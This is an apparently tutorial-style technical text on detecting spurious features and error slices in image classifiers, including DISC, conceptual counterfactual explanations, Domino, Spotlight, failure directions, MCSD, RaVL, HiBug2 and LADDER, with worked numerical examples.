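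0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 0.9

In environment 2, 10% of the cats are on beds and the score is 0.1. In environment 3, 50% are on beds and the score is 0.5. "Wrinkle" might appear in 80%, 30% and 40% of the cat photographs in environments 1, 2 and 3, because cats lie on crumpled blankets as well as beds. "Animal shape" is the outline of a cat, which every cat has, so its score varies only slightly, depending on how clearly the photographs show the outline.

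| Concept | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| Wrinkle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Animal shape | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.002 |

The concept sensitivity is the variance in the last column. For "bed" it is ((0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)²)/3 = 0.32/3, or about 0.107. The three concepts have similar mean scores, with "animal shape" ranked first, but the variance for "bed" is 64 times that for "animal shape".

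Variance measures absolute differences, so it depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores for "animal shape" were ten times as large (6.0, 5.0 and 5.5), their variance would be 0.167 and the shape of a cat would look more spurious than the bed, even though its scores would still vary by the same small proportion. Concepts are comparable only if their CAVs have similar lengths and the images are similarly spread out along each one.

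Under this formula, the score also depends on what the network has yet to learn. Once the network gives every training image its correct label with full confidence, t − p is zero everywhere and so is every concept's sensitivity. The slides by Wu and colleagues describe stable concept importance as a necessary condition for an ideal model, but it isn't sufficient, because a network that has memorised its training data would also meet it. Memorisation doesn't seem to have hidden the problem in ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with several known spurious features. There the average sensitivity of the three leading concepts rose during ERM training and stayed high, while under DISC it fell almost to zero.

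### Dominant classes and a sign problem

DISC also has to determine which class a concept favours, because it will add the concept's images to the other classes. It sums each class's tendency scores over the environments and picks the class with the highest total as the concept's *dominant class*. In the example, "bed" has a total of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for "cat". In a two-class task, any probability a network adds to "cat" is taken from "dog", so the scores for "dog" are the same numbers with a minus sign and their total is −1.5, which makes "cat" the dominant class.

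This result depends on using −M_j. The definition published by Wu and colleagues has no minus sign and multiplies the CAV by the gradient of the loss itself. As written, it gives "bed" a total of −1.5 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", which makes "dog" the dominant class. DISC would then add bed images to the cats and strengthen the shortcut it is meant to remove.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses the opposite sign. It analyses squared error, and its expression for M_j is the data multiplied by (label − prediction), which is the direction training moves the weights. The paper's verbal explanation also fits the negative gradient, since it refers to the "updated decision boundary" lining up with the CAV. The slides by Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient by an unspecified factor λ, and a negative λ would resolve the problem. The instructions published with their code describe the step only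 in words.

Reversing the sign doesn't change the variance of any class's scores. In a task with two classes, each concept therefore keeps its sensitivity, and only the dominant class changes. With more classes, the sensitivity can also change, because DISC uses the variance of the dominant class's scores, and the new dominant class's scores may have a different variance.

The published results suggest that the experiments used the right sign. In the cat-and-dog task, Wu and colleagues list "wrinkle" and "bed" under "cat", and "bench" and "tree" under "dog". In Waterbirds, "bamboo" and "forest" appear under "landbird". The definition as written would likely have swapped these lists, so anyone who implements DISC from the paper should use the negative gradient.

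### Mixing concept images into the other classes

For each class, DISC takes the concepts that favour that class and divides each concept's sensitivity by the total to get its sampling probability. All three concepts in the example favour "cat", and their variances add up to 0.155. "Bed" gets a probability of 0.107/0.155, or about 0.69. "Wrinkle" gets 0.30 and "animal shape" gets 0.01.

DISC then draws training images from the other classes, in this case dogs, and blends each with a concept image drawn according to these probabilities:

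new image = λ × training image + (1 − λ) × concept image

The label stays "dog", unlike in ordinary *mixup*, a common training technique that blends two labelled images and their labels in the same proportion. The weight λ is drawn at random from a beta distribution between 0 and 1, with values near the middle the most likely. On average the two pictures contribute equally, so the result looks more like a double exposure than a photograph of a dog on a bed. Out of 100 such images, about 69 would contain a bed, 30 wrinkles and one the outline of a cat.

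Real banks are larger, which changes each concept's share of the draws. Suppose the bank contained 100 stable concepts favouring "cat", each with the same variance as "animal shape". Together they would receive 52% of the draws, and the share for "bed" would fall from 69% to 33%. Removing irrelevant concepts therefore affects the correction as well as the running time.

Wu and colleagues prefer adding beds to the dogs over removing beds from the cats. They cite earlier work by Khani and Liang, who found that removing spurious features can hurt accuracy. The full procedure, after the initial clustering, repeats these steps in every epoch:

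1. Reshuffle the cluster numbers and form the environments.
2. Compute a CAV for each concept from the current network.
3. Compute each concept's tendency scores, sensitivity and dominant class.
4. For each class, blend images from the other classes with images of the concepts that favour it, and update the network on the blended images.

The network changes as it trains, so DISC must recompute the CAVs and scores, which takes a lot of computation. In Wu and colleagues' code, the example command for the cat-and-dog task runs for 100 epochs with every category in the bank, which could require fitting up to 22,400 support vector machines. Recomputing lets DISC respond if the network drops one shortcut and takes up another. To report which concepts were spurious overall, Wu and colleagues add up each concept's sensitivity over all the epochs.

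### What the user has to supply

DISC computes its scores without labels for spurious features, but the user must make some decisions, such as which categories of the concept bank to include. Wu and colleagues chose these categories from general knowledge of each dataset.

| Dataset | Concept categories | Clusters per class |
|---|---|---|
| MetaShift cats and dogs | All six | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Colour, texture, nature | 3 |
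| FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land use) | Colour, texture, nature, city | 3 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Colour, texture | 3 |

This is meant to avoid absurd blends, such as a satellite image mixed with a horse, and to save computation. DISC also filters out concepts that seem irrelevant to the dataset. But choosing the categories is already part of the discovery. The Waterbirds experiment leaves out the "others" category, which contains "bird" and "beak", while "forest", "lake" and "sea" are in "nature". Most of the remaining objects and places are backgrounds, so DISC is unlikely to flag the bird itself as spurious. The cat-and-dog task tests this more strictly, since its bank includes "cat", "dog" and "paw".

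Choosing which concept categories to use can also exclude the right answer. Hair is one of the seven known spurious features in the skin-lesion data, and the bank has a "hair" concept, but that concept is in the excluded "others" category too. DISC can then only identify a similar concept that remains in the bank, perhaps a texture such as "fibrous" or "lined".

The user also has to set the number of clusters. Wu and colleagues chose it with the Silhouette score, as GEORGE does, and found that about three clusters per class generally worked best. They suspect that with more clusters, the variance starts to reflect unimportant differences between small subsets. The groups in Waterbirds were so uneven that Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to the minority group during training, which requires group labels. They trained on the other datasets without group labels.

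### Explaining a single mistake

CAVs can also be used to explain why a network misclassified a particular image. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) introduced a method for this, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. Two of them later worked on DISC. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, and CCE expresses that change in terms of concepts. If a network misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog, CCE might show that adding "stripes" to the embedding would correct the prediction.

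CCE starts with a bank of 170 concepts and learns a CAV for each, usually from 100 images with the concept and 100 without. It discards any concept whose support vector machine is less than 70% accurate on new images, which left 168. For a misclassified image x with correct label y, it then looks for a weight w_i for each concept vector c_i that minimises

loss(h(g(x) + the sum of w_i × c_i), y) + 0.1 × |w|₁ + 0.01 × |w|₂

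Here h is the network's last layer, and the vectors are scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the example images. The first term falls as the prediction moves towards the correct label. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the explanation short. The third discourages large weights.

CCE also limits the weights to keep the explanation realistic, so it can't add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that it lacks. Abid and colleagues showed why this matters using a network whose training images showed dogs only with water or with beds. When the network misclassified a dog that was already near water, a simpler version of CCE that tried each concept separately still suggested adding both water and a bed. With the limits in place, the score for water dropped.

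They tested CCE on 20 networks, each trained on 750 pictures of five kinds of animal. In each training set, one animal appeared only with a particular concept, such as dogs only in snow. They then collected 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without the concept and checked whether CCE ranked the missing concept among its top three. It did so for 95% of the pictures on average. Trying each concept separately did so for 91%, so the joint optimisation added only a little here. On control networks trained without the planted link, the figure was 4%, which suggests that CCE was responding to what the networks had learned and not just to the concept's absence from the pictures.

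CCE can therefore succeed where DISC can't, such as when every dog in the training data stands in snow. From a single misclassified image of a dog on grass, CCE can suggest that the absence of snow caused the error. It needs only the network, a concept bank and the image's correct label, not the training data.

Abid and colleagues also tried their method on a pneumothorax detector trained only on frontal chest X-rays. They gave the method 150 side-view X-rays from another hospital that the detector had misclassified. For all 150, the concept whose removal would help most was "lateral view".

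On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues found that DISC and CCE associated similar concepts with a "landbird" prediction. DISC describes a whole class and tracks the network during training, while CCE explains one image, or one batch of images, after training. CCE also requires someone to find the mistakes first, and its explanation of one mistake doesn't show how many others have the same cause.

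## Searching held-out data for groups the model gets wrong

Slice discovery methods search a model's results on a whole held-out dataset for groups of similar examples that contain many errors, since a single mistake may be a fluke.

Looking for such groups by eye is slow. In their introduction to Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, to detect cars in 50,000 held-out photographs. Its AUC was 0.998, but it misclassified 155 photographs, and it was hard to find a pattern by scrolling through them. Several showed cars but were labelled as having none, so the network was right about them. Domino returned a slice of 15 photographs of car interiors, most of which the network had missed or recognised with low confidence. Other slices contained off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The images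 in a sixth slice had nothing obvious in common.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem as taking a trained classifier h and n labelled examples (x, y), and returning a set of *slicing functions*. Each function ψ takes an example and its label, and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. Because ψ can use the label, a slice can be "cats on leashes" and not just "animals on leashes". In practice, most methods return a score instead of 0 or 1, so that a person can look at the highest-ranked examples first.

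As before, the model must *underperform* on the slices by at least the margin ε, and the slices must be *coherent*, or recognisable to a person in the field. If S_u = 1 marks the members of a true error slice u, the method succeeds when, for every u, it returns some slicing function ψ_v with

P(S_u = 1 | ψ_v(x, y) = 1) > β

where β is a chosen threshold. With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the examples that ψ_v selects must belong to the true slice. The criterion doesn't require ψ_v to find the whole slice. A function that selects 20 of 500 cats on leashes, and nothing else, satisfies it perfectly. That may be enough to show a developer what goes wrong, but not how many images it affects.

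The search should use examples the classifier didn't train on. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a deep network's mistakes on its training data are a poor guide to how it will handle new data. But held-out data may be scarce. If a slice makes up 1% of 5,000 held-out images and the model gets 40% of it wrong, a method has only 20 mistakes from that slice to work with.

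Underperformance is easy to calculate, but there is no formula for whether a person would recognise a slice as a coherent group. Methods therefore use a geometric substitute, embedding the examples and assuming that a coherent slice occupies a region with a simple shape, such as a ball or one side of a flat boundary. The methods differ largely in the shape they assume.

### The cells of the confusion matrix

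The simplest method groups examples by their true label and predicted label, without using the images themselves. These groups are the cells of a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts the examples in each group. For cats and dogs, the four cells are cats predicted as cats, cats predicted as dogs, dogs predicted as cats and dogs predicted as dogs. Eyuboglu and colleagues use each cell as a slice. They include this baseline to find out when a more complicated method is worth using.

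The baseline can work well if the model relies heavily on one spurious feature. If a model classified Waterbirds images by background alone, the cell "landbird predicted as waterbird" would contain exactly the landbirds on water.

Grouping images into cells by true and predicted class works less well when one type of error has several causes. If a network mistakes cats for dogs when they are on leashes and also when the light is poor, both kinds of photograph end up in the same cell. The number of cells also grows with the square of the number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes produce a million cells, far more than the 50,000 images to put in them.

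### Domino's embeddings

Domino has three steps, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call embed, slice and describe. For ordinary photographs, the embed step uses CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. The networks were trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and a text with similar meanings have vectors close together.

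Each training step uses a batch of image–text pairs. For image i, with vector u_i, the loss is

−log [ exp(u_i · t_i / τ) / the sum over j of exp(u_i · t_j / τ) ]

Here t_i is the vector of the image's own text, the sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the image matches its own text much better than the other texts. A corresponding loss compares each text with all the images in the batch.

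An image vector has to encode both the cat and the leash for a photograph to match "a cat on a leash" better than "a cat on a sofa". Encoding the leash is less useful for a network that only learns to tell cats from dogs, unless it uses leashes as a clue. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain similarly why a classifier's own embeddings can work fairly well for finding slices caused by a spurious correlation, but less well for finding other slices.

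CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a similar pair of networks on 89,651 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. For brain activity, they used 6,254 recordings with neurologists' reports. Only this preparatory training needs text, so the dataset Domino searches can consist of images and labels alone. They also warn that embeddings learned from web data may reflect social biases, which could affect which failures Domino finds.

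### Domino's mixture model

The second step is to find groups of examples that are close together in the embedding space and contain many errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each example's loss to its embedding and running an ordinary clustering algorithm often failed, probably because the other numbers in the embedding outweighed the loss.

Domino instead extends the Gaussian mixture model to include the true and predicted labels. The model treats the data as if each example came about in the following way. First, chance assigns the example to a slice j, with probability P(S_j). The embedding z then comes from that slice's bell-shaped cluster, which can have a different width in each dimension. The true label y and the predicted label ŷ come from the slice's own label frequencies, independently of each other and of the embedding. Domino chooses the parameters that maximise

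the sum over examples i of log [ the sum over slices j of P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ ]

It does this with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between calculating each example's probability of belonging to each current slice and using those probabilities to update the slices' centres, widths and label frequencies.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 the labels have no effect, and the method becomes ordinary clustering. A high γ favours slices in which nearly all examples have the same true label and the same predicted label, even if the images are less alike.

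In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a cat on a leash as a dog. Slice A is a large group of assorted pets, and slice B is a small group of mostly cats that the classifier labels as dogs.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all examples, P(S) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Density at this photograph's embedding, P(z given S) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the true label "cat" | 0.5 | 0.95 |
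| Probability of the predicted label "dog" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The embedding fits slice B a little better, but slice A is nine times as large. At γ = 0, slice A scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and slice B scores 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so the photograph belongs to slice B with probability 0.003/0.021, or 0.14. At γ = 1, the labels multiply slice A's score by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and slice B's by 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. At γ = 10, these factors become 0.25¹⁰ and 0.855¹⁰.

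| γ | Score for slice A | Score for slice B | Probability of slice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0026 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.000000017 | 0.00063 | above 0.999 |

If the classifier had correctly labelled the same photograph as a cat, the photograph's probability of belonging to slice B at γ = 10 would be about 0.00001. So two almost identical photographs can end up in different slices if the classifier gets only one of them right.

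Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments, and their introductory examples use weights of 20 and 40. Weights this large make sense for real embeddings, which have many dimensions. Domino usually compresses large embeddings to 128 numbers and multiplies the densities for all of them. If slice A's density were 10% higher than slice B's in each dimension, the embedding would favour slice A by a factor of 1.1^128, or about 200,000. With γ = 10, the labels in the example favour slice B by a similar factor, 3.42^10, or about 220,000. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model doesn't underperform on them.

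The mixture model covers the whole dataset, including the parts the classifier gets right. Domino therefore fits more slices than needed (25 in the experiments) and returns those where the true and predicted labels differ most. For each class, it takes the absolute difference between the class's share of the true labels and its share of the predicted labels, then adds up these differences. In slice B, 95% of the true labels but 10% of the predicted labels are "cat", a difference of 0.85. The difference for "dog" is also 0.85, so slice B scores 1.7 out of a possible 2, while slice A scores 0.

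This measure fails when opposite errors cancel out. A slice containing equal numbers of cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats would score 0, even though every prediction is wrong. Domino reduces this risk by starting each slice with examples that come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from ordinary clusters of the embeddings instead, the slices mixed different types of error too much.

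### Domino's descriptions

The third step uses CLIP's text network to find a phrase for each slice. Domino averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to images that are more likely to belong to it. It then subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result.

Subtracting the class average keeps the class name from always scoring highest. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much an image resembles a cat and one for how much it suggests a leash. The slice average might be (0.8, 0.5) and the average for all cats (0.8, 0.1). Without the subtraction, the phrase "cat", at (0.9, 0.1), would score 0.77 and "leash", at (0.1, 0.9), would score 0.53. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.4), so "cat" scores 0.04 and "leash" scores 0.36.

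Domino chooses each slice's description from a list of phrases prepared in advance. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For celebrity portraits, they wrote 30 templates with blanks and had a language model fill them in. For X-rays, they used 159,830 phrases from physicians' reports. Domino always returns the best-matching phrase on the list, so even an incoherent slice gets a description.

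### Spotlight: one region of high loss

Before Domino, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, proposed looking only for regions of the embedding space where the average loss is high, without dividing up the rest. A spotlight is a ball with centre μ and precision τ, and an example with embedding x_i gets the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ × |x_i − μ|², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The method moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss

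the sum of k_i × ℓ_i / the sum of k_i

while keeping the sum of the weights above a minimum size S. Without this minimum, the best spotlight would be a tiny ball around the single worst example.

For instance, if τ = 0.25, the ball has a radius of 2. Four images at distances of 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 from the centre get weights of 1, 0.75, 0.44 and 0. If their losses are 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 3.0, the weighted average is 1.54. The fourth image has the highest loss but is outside the ball, so it doesn't affect the average.

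The search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink, using a penalty to keep it from becoming too small. D'Eon and colleagues describe the penalty as applying only to spotlights that are too small, but their published formula would also penalise ones that are too large. They settled on a minimum size of 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Smaller spotlights contained too few examples to show a pattern, and larger ones included too much. To find another spotlight, the method reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again.

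Requiring examples to be close together filters out some label errors. In a set of Amazon product reviews, almost all the individual reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled. One, for example, complained that "one star is too high" but had a rating of four or five stars. The first spotlight instead found reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English consistently labelled as negative.

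A spotlight can also cover several classes, whereas GEORGE clusters each class separately. On ImageNet, one spotlight contained many breeds of dog that the network confused with each other. However, the loss doesn't show which way an error went. A cat classified as a dog with 95% confidence has the same loss as a dog classified as a cat with 95% confidence, so a spotlight can mix the two. Domino avoids this by modelling the true and predicted labels separately.

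The original Spotlight uses the embeddings of the model under examination rather than CLIP's. It needs only embeddings and losses, not class predictions, and d'Eon and colleagues also applied it to a system that predicts film ratings.

### Failure directions: a line from easy to hard

A different approach is to look for the direction in the embedding space along which a class gets harder. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) take all the held-out images of one class and train a linear support vector machine to separate those the network got right from those it got wrong. With c_i = 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an error, the support vector machine chooses a vector w and a number b that minimise

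½ |w|² + C × the sum of max(0, 1 − c_i × (w · x_i + b))

The first term favours a wide margin between the two sets, and the second penalises images inside the margin or on the wrong side. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. Errors are usually much rarer than correct predictions, so the method gives them extra weight.

The resulting number w · x + b, the *decision value*, ranks every image in the class from hard to easy. Among the cats in CIFAR-10, white cats on grass were at the hard end and brown cats at the easy end. A developer can also rank images that the network has not classified, and so choose new training images that are likely to be hard.

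Jain and colleagues use CLIP embeddings because the network's own embeddings can be affected by memorisation. If a network has memorised the few images of old women in its training set, its embeddings of them may be far from its embeddings of unseen images of old women. A direction learned from one set of images might then not apply to the other.

The method can also use CLIP to describe the direction in words. It takes the vector of a specific caption, such as "a photo of a cat on a leash", and subtracts the vector of a general one, "a photo of a cat". It then scales the difference to length 1 and calculates the result's decision value. The caption with the lowest value describes the hardest images. (A formula in the paper's appendix picks the highest value, which would return the caption for the easiest images under the paper's own definitions.) This method compares captions with the boundary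 between errors and correct predictions, whereas Domino compares phrases with the average image in a slice.

The support vector machine's accuracy on images it didn't train on shows how consistent the failure is. Jain and colleagues average its accuracy on the model's errors and on the model's correct predictions, so guessing scores 50%. They trained networks to distinguish old faces from young ones, strengthening the correlation between age and gender each time, and the score rose with the correlation. A low score doesn't rule out a failing slice, since the errors may form a pattern that a flat boundary can't capture.

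One such pattern arises when a class has two opposite failures. Suppose a network fails on very small and very large cats, and size varies along a single line in the embedding. The errors are then at both ends of the line with the correct predictions in between, so no single cut separates the errors from the correct predictions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failures and that their method finds only the most prominent one.

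### MCSD: coherence as part of the objective

Domino, Spotlight and failure directions encourage coherence indirectly, through the shape of the region they look for. Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD; Yu et al., AAAI) measures coherence directly and maximises it together with the loss.

The method is based on the common assumption that images occupy a thin, curved surface, or *manifold*, within the embedding space. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like two towns on opposite sides of a mountain. MCSD approximates the surface by linking each image to its 10 nearest neighbours. It sets q_ij = 1 if image j is one of the 10 nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The *manifold compactness* of a slice S is

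(1/|S|) × the sum of q_ij over all pairs i, j in S

where |S| is the number of images in the slice. This is the average number of an image's 10 nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If the images in a slice have 8 of their 10 neighbours there on average, its compactness is 8.

Manifold compactness follows links between neighbouring points, so a slice can be long or curved and still count as coherent. Yu and colleagues compared it with variance, which measures how far points spread from their average. Among celebrity portraits, blond men should be a more coherent group than blond people in general, but their variance was higher (39.6 against 36.2). In samples of equal size, the manifold compactness of blond men was about nine times that of blond people in general.

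To find a slice, MCSD gives each of the n images a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

the sum of w_i × ℓ_i + λ × the sum of w_i × w_j × q_ij over all pairs i, j

The sum of the weights can't exceed αn, where α is the largest share of the data that the slice may contain. Yu and colleagues set α to 5% for datasets with fewer than 5,000 images and to 1% for larger ones. The images with the highest weights form the slice.

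Suppose the slice can contain three images and λ is 1. Three unrelated images with a loss of 3 each score 9. Three photographs of cats on leashes with a loss of 2 each score 6 for their losses, plus 6 more if each has the other two among its neighbours, for a total of 12. If λ were below 0.5, the unrelated images would score higher.

A large λ can cause the opposite problem. An image can contribute up to 10 links, but with two classes, a mistake at 95% confidence has a loss of only about 3. With λ at 1, a tight group of correctly classified images could therefore score higher than a looser group of serious errors. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues guard against this by finding slices in one half of the held-out data and testing them on the other. They then choose the λ that gives the highest compactness among the values whose slices have accuracy at least 15 percentage points below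 the overall level.

MCSD's optimisation is slower than Domino's, taking 39.1 seconds rather than 1.3 on 3,056 portraits of blond people. MCSD also finds only one slice at a time, so users who want more must remove the first slice and run MCSD again. It outputs a list of images rather than a slicing function, so applying the slice to new data requires training another classifier to recognise its members. However, MCSD works for any task with a loss for each example. It found slices of photographs taken at night for a network that locates pedestrians and traffic lights in driving scenes.

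Including coherence can also help find errors that recur in new data. Yu and colleagues tested this on blond people in the celebrity portraits, whom the network classified with 76.4% accuracy overall. With λ at 0, MCSD selected the images with the highest loss, and the network's accuracy on the matching slice of new images was 27.8%. Raising λ to 0.8 made the slice more coherent and better at picking out new errors, lowering accuracy to 18.1%. With λ at 3, accuracy rose to 45.1% because MCSD included fewer errors to keep similar images together.

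## Finding the feature behind a failing slice

A slice discovery method might return the X-rays of collapsed lungs that a classifier misses. Most of those X-rays show no chest drain, so looking at them won't reveal that the classifier relies on drains. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate flowers with butterflies. It does badly on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers. Someone who looks through the misclassified butterfly images sees wings, leaves and sky, and still has to work out that the model fails because there are no flowers.

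Several newer methods try to identify the feature itself. Each needs something that Domino doesn't, such as candidate image regions, sentences that mention the feature, or labels for every concept.

### Comparing regions: RaVL

RaVL (Region-aware Vision-Language learning) examines vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The same comparison works for part of an image, so RaVL can measure how closely a patch of flowers matches the word "butterfly".

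RaVL first cuts each labelled held-out image into regions, using either a grid or boxes that a program draws around likely objects. It computes an embedding for each region with the model's own image network and clusters the regions with k-medoids, a method similar to k-means in which each cluster's centre is an actual data point. It uses the Silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. One cluster might contain flowers, another wings and a third grass.

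For each cluster c and label y, RaVL compares p_in, the accuracy on images that have a region in the cluster, with p_out, the accuracy on images that don't. The *cluster influence score* then tests whether the regions contribute to errors. It considers only labels for which images with the feature do worse (p_in < p_out). In each misclassified image that has the feature, RaVL finds the region that best matches the wrong class the model chose. The score is

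H(c, y) = the share of these images in which that region belongs to cluster c

RaVL takes the highest value over all labels and discards clusters that score below 0.25. It ranks the rest by the *cluster performance gap*,

G(c, y) = w × (p_in − p_out), where w = 2 × min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of images with and without the feature. The weight w is 1 when half the images have the feature and close to 0 when almost all or almost none do, so a few images can't produce a large gap by chance. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of G over the labels.

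In an invented example, the flower cluster might give these results:

| Label | With flowers | Without flowers | w | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 80 images, 90% correct | 20 images, 40% correct | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Beetle | 30 images, 50% correct | 70 images, 90% correct | 0.6 | −0.24 |

The total gap is 0.44. If a flower is the region closest to "butterfly" in 12 of the 15 misclassified beetle images with flowers, the influence score is 0.8 and the method keeps the cluster. A cluster of beetle shells could have an equally large gap, because the model recognises beetles better when the shell is visible. But a shell seldom makes an image resemble the wrong class, so that cluster should have a low influence score and be removed.

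Varma and colleagues tested both scores on models with planted features. Where the planted correlation was strongest, ranking regions by both scores gave a top ten in which an average of 83.3% showed the planted feature, compared with 66.7% using the gap alone. In these tests on photographs, they gave RaVL the dataset's annotated object boxes. Cruder regions might put a flower and the butterfly in the same box. The method also seems best suited to features that occupy one part of an image, since no region can isolate poor lighting or overall blur.

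RaVL also found influential features in public models where nobody had planted any. Shop signs raised a CLIP model's accuracy on "fast food restaurant" by 48.2 percentage points. In a medical model, metal clips on the patient's clothing raised accuracy on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, by 15.3 points. RaVL's scores don't distinguish features like the clips, which have nothing to do with the heart, from features like a restaurant's sign, which is fair evidence of what it sells. As with DISC, a person has to make that judgement, and they also have to name each cluster.

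### Searching combinations of tags: HiBug2

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) names features before looking for slices, using GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to describe every image. An *attribute* is a property such as "object colour", and a *tag* is one of its values, such as "white". To find useful attributes, HiBug2 shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and has it list the differences. It also requests attributes that could make similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, including its sharpness and lighting. GPT then gives each image one tag per attribute.

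A slice is any combination of tags, such as "white" and "not holding an item". With 30 attributes of four tags each, there would be 4,060 ways to choose three attributes and 4³ = 64 ways to fill them in, which makes 259,840 slices of three tags. HiBug2 avoids checking them all by building long combinations from short ones:

1. Count the images with each tag and drop tags with fewer than 10 images.
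2. Join pairs of surviving slices that differ in only one attribute, which gives slices with one more tag.
3. Drop the new slices with fewer than 10 images, and repeat.
4. Keep slices with accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure, but remove any that do better than the shorter combination they extend.

The search can safely drop small slices early because adding a tag never increases the number of images. It can't safely drop accurate slices early, because a network might do well on white teddy bears in general but badly on ones that are sitting down. For slices of three tags, this search was about 115 times faster than checking every combination. Tagging takes most of the time, and Chen and colleagues estimate about 30 minutes in total for 10,000 images with 50 parallel queries.

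On photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, the search found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another vision-language model. ResNet18 confused white teddy bears with polar bears when the teddy bears weren't holding anything. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

Some of these slices share a fault. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices.

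Some slices may have low accuracy only by chance. If a network were 78% accurate on every kind of image, its accuracy on a slice of ten images would still fall more than 20 points below that about 5% of the time. A search through tens of thousands of combinations could therefore find many small slices like this.

GPT can also assign the wrong tags, though Chen and colleagues argue that a few errors won't change a slice's average performance much. This is reasonable for large slices, but replacing three images in a slice of ten can change its accuracy by up to 30 points. Tagging errors may also coincide with the classifier's errors, since a blurred bear, for example, is hard for both models to recognise.

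### Hypotheses from retrieved sentences: LADDER

HiBug2 can find only the attributes on its list. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's embeddings to select relevant sentences, then has a language model propose attributes from them.

LADDER first learns a projection π that maps the classifier's embeddings into the shared image–text space of a model such as CLIP. For each class, it computes

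Δ = the average of π(embedding) over correctly classified images − the average over misclassified images

It then retrieves the sentences whose text embeddings have the highest dot product with Δ. These should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack, such as a chest tube. For the CXR14 chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues used sentences from another dataset's radiology reports, and several of the top sentences for pneumothorax mentioned chest tubes.

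A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the top 100 sentences for medical images or 200 for ordinary photographs, but no images. It proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each. For each attribute, LADDER averages the embeddings of the test sentences and scores each image by its similarity to that average. Images that score below a threshold presumably lack the attribute. They form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the whole class.

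For "chest tubes", the network was right on about 98% of the pneumothorax films that LADDER scored as having the attribute and 31% of those it scored as lacking it. This gap may exaggerate the effect of the drains, because LADDER scores the films using the network's own embeddings, which already tend to separate the films the network classifies as pneumothorax from the others. If the "chest tube" direction partly follows this division, it will separate right answers from wrong ones even where the drains make no difference. Independent labels for drains, such as those Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist made, would avoid this problem.

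When Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model patient and scanner records instead of sentences, they could use independent values. They then applied LADDER to a network that detects breast cancer in mammograms and found that its accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. Image captions would be unlikely to reveal this difference.

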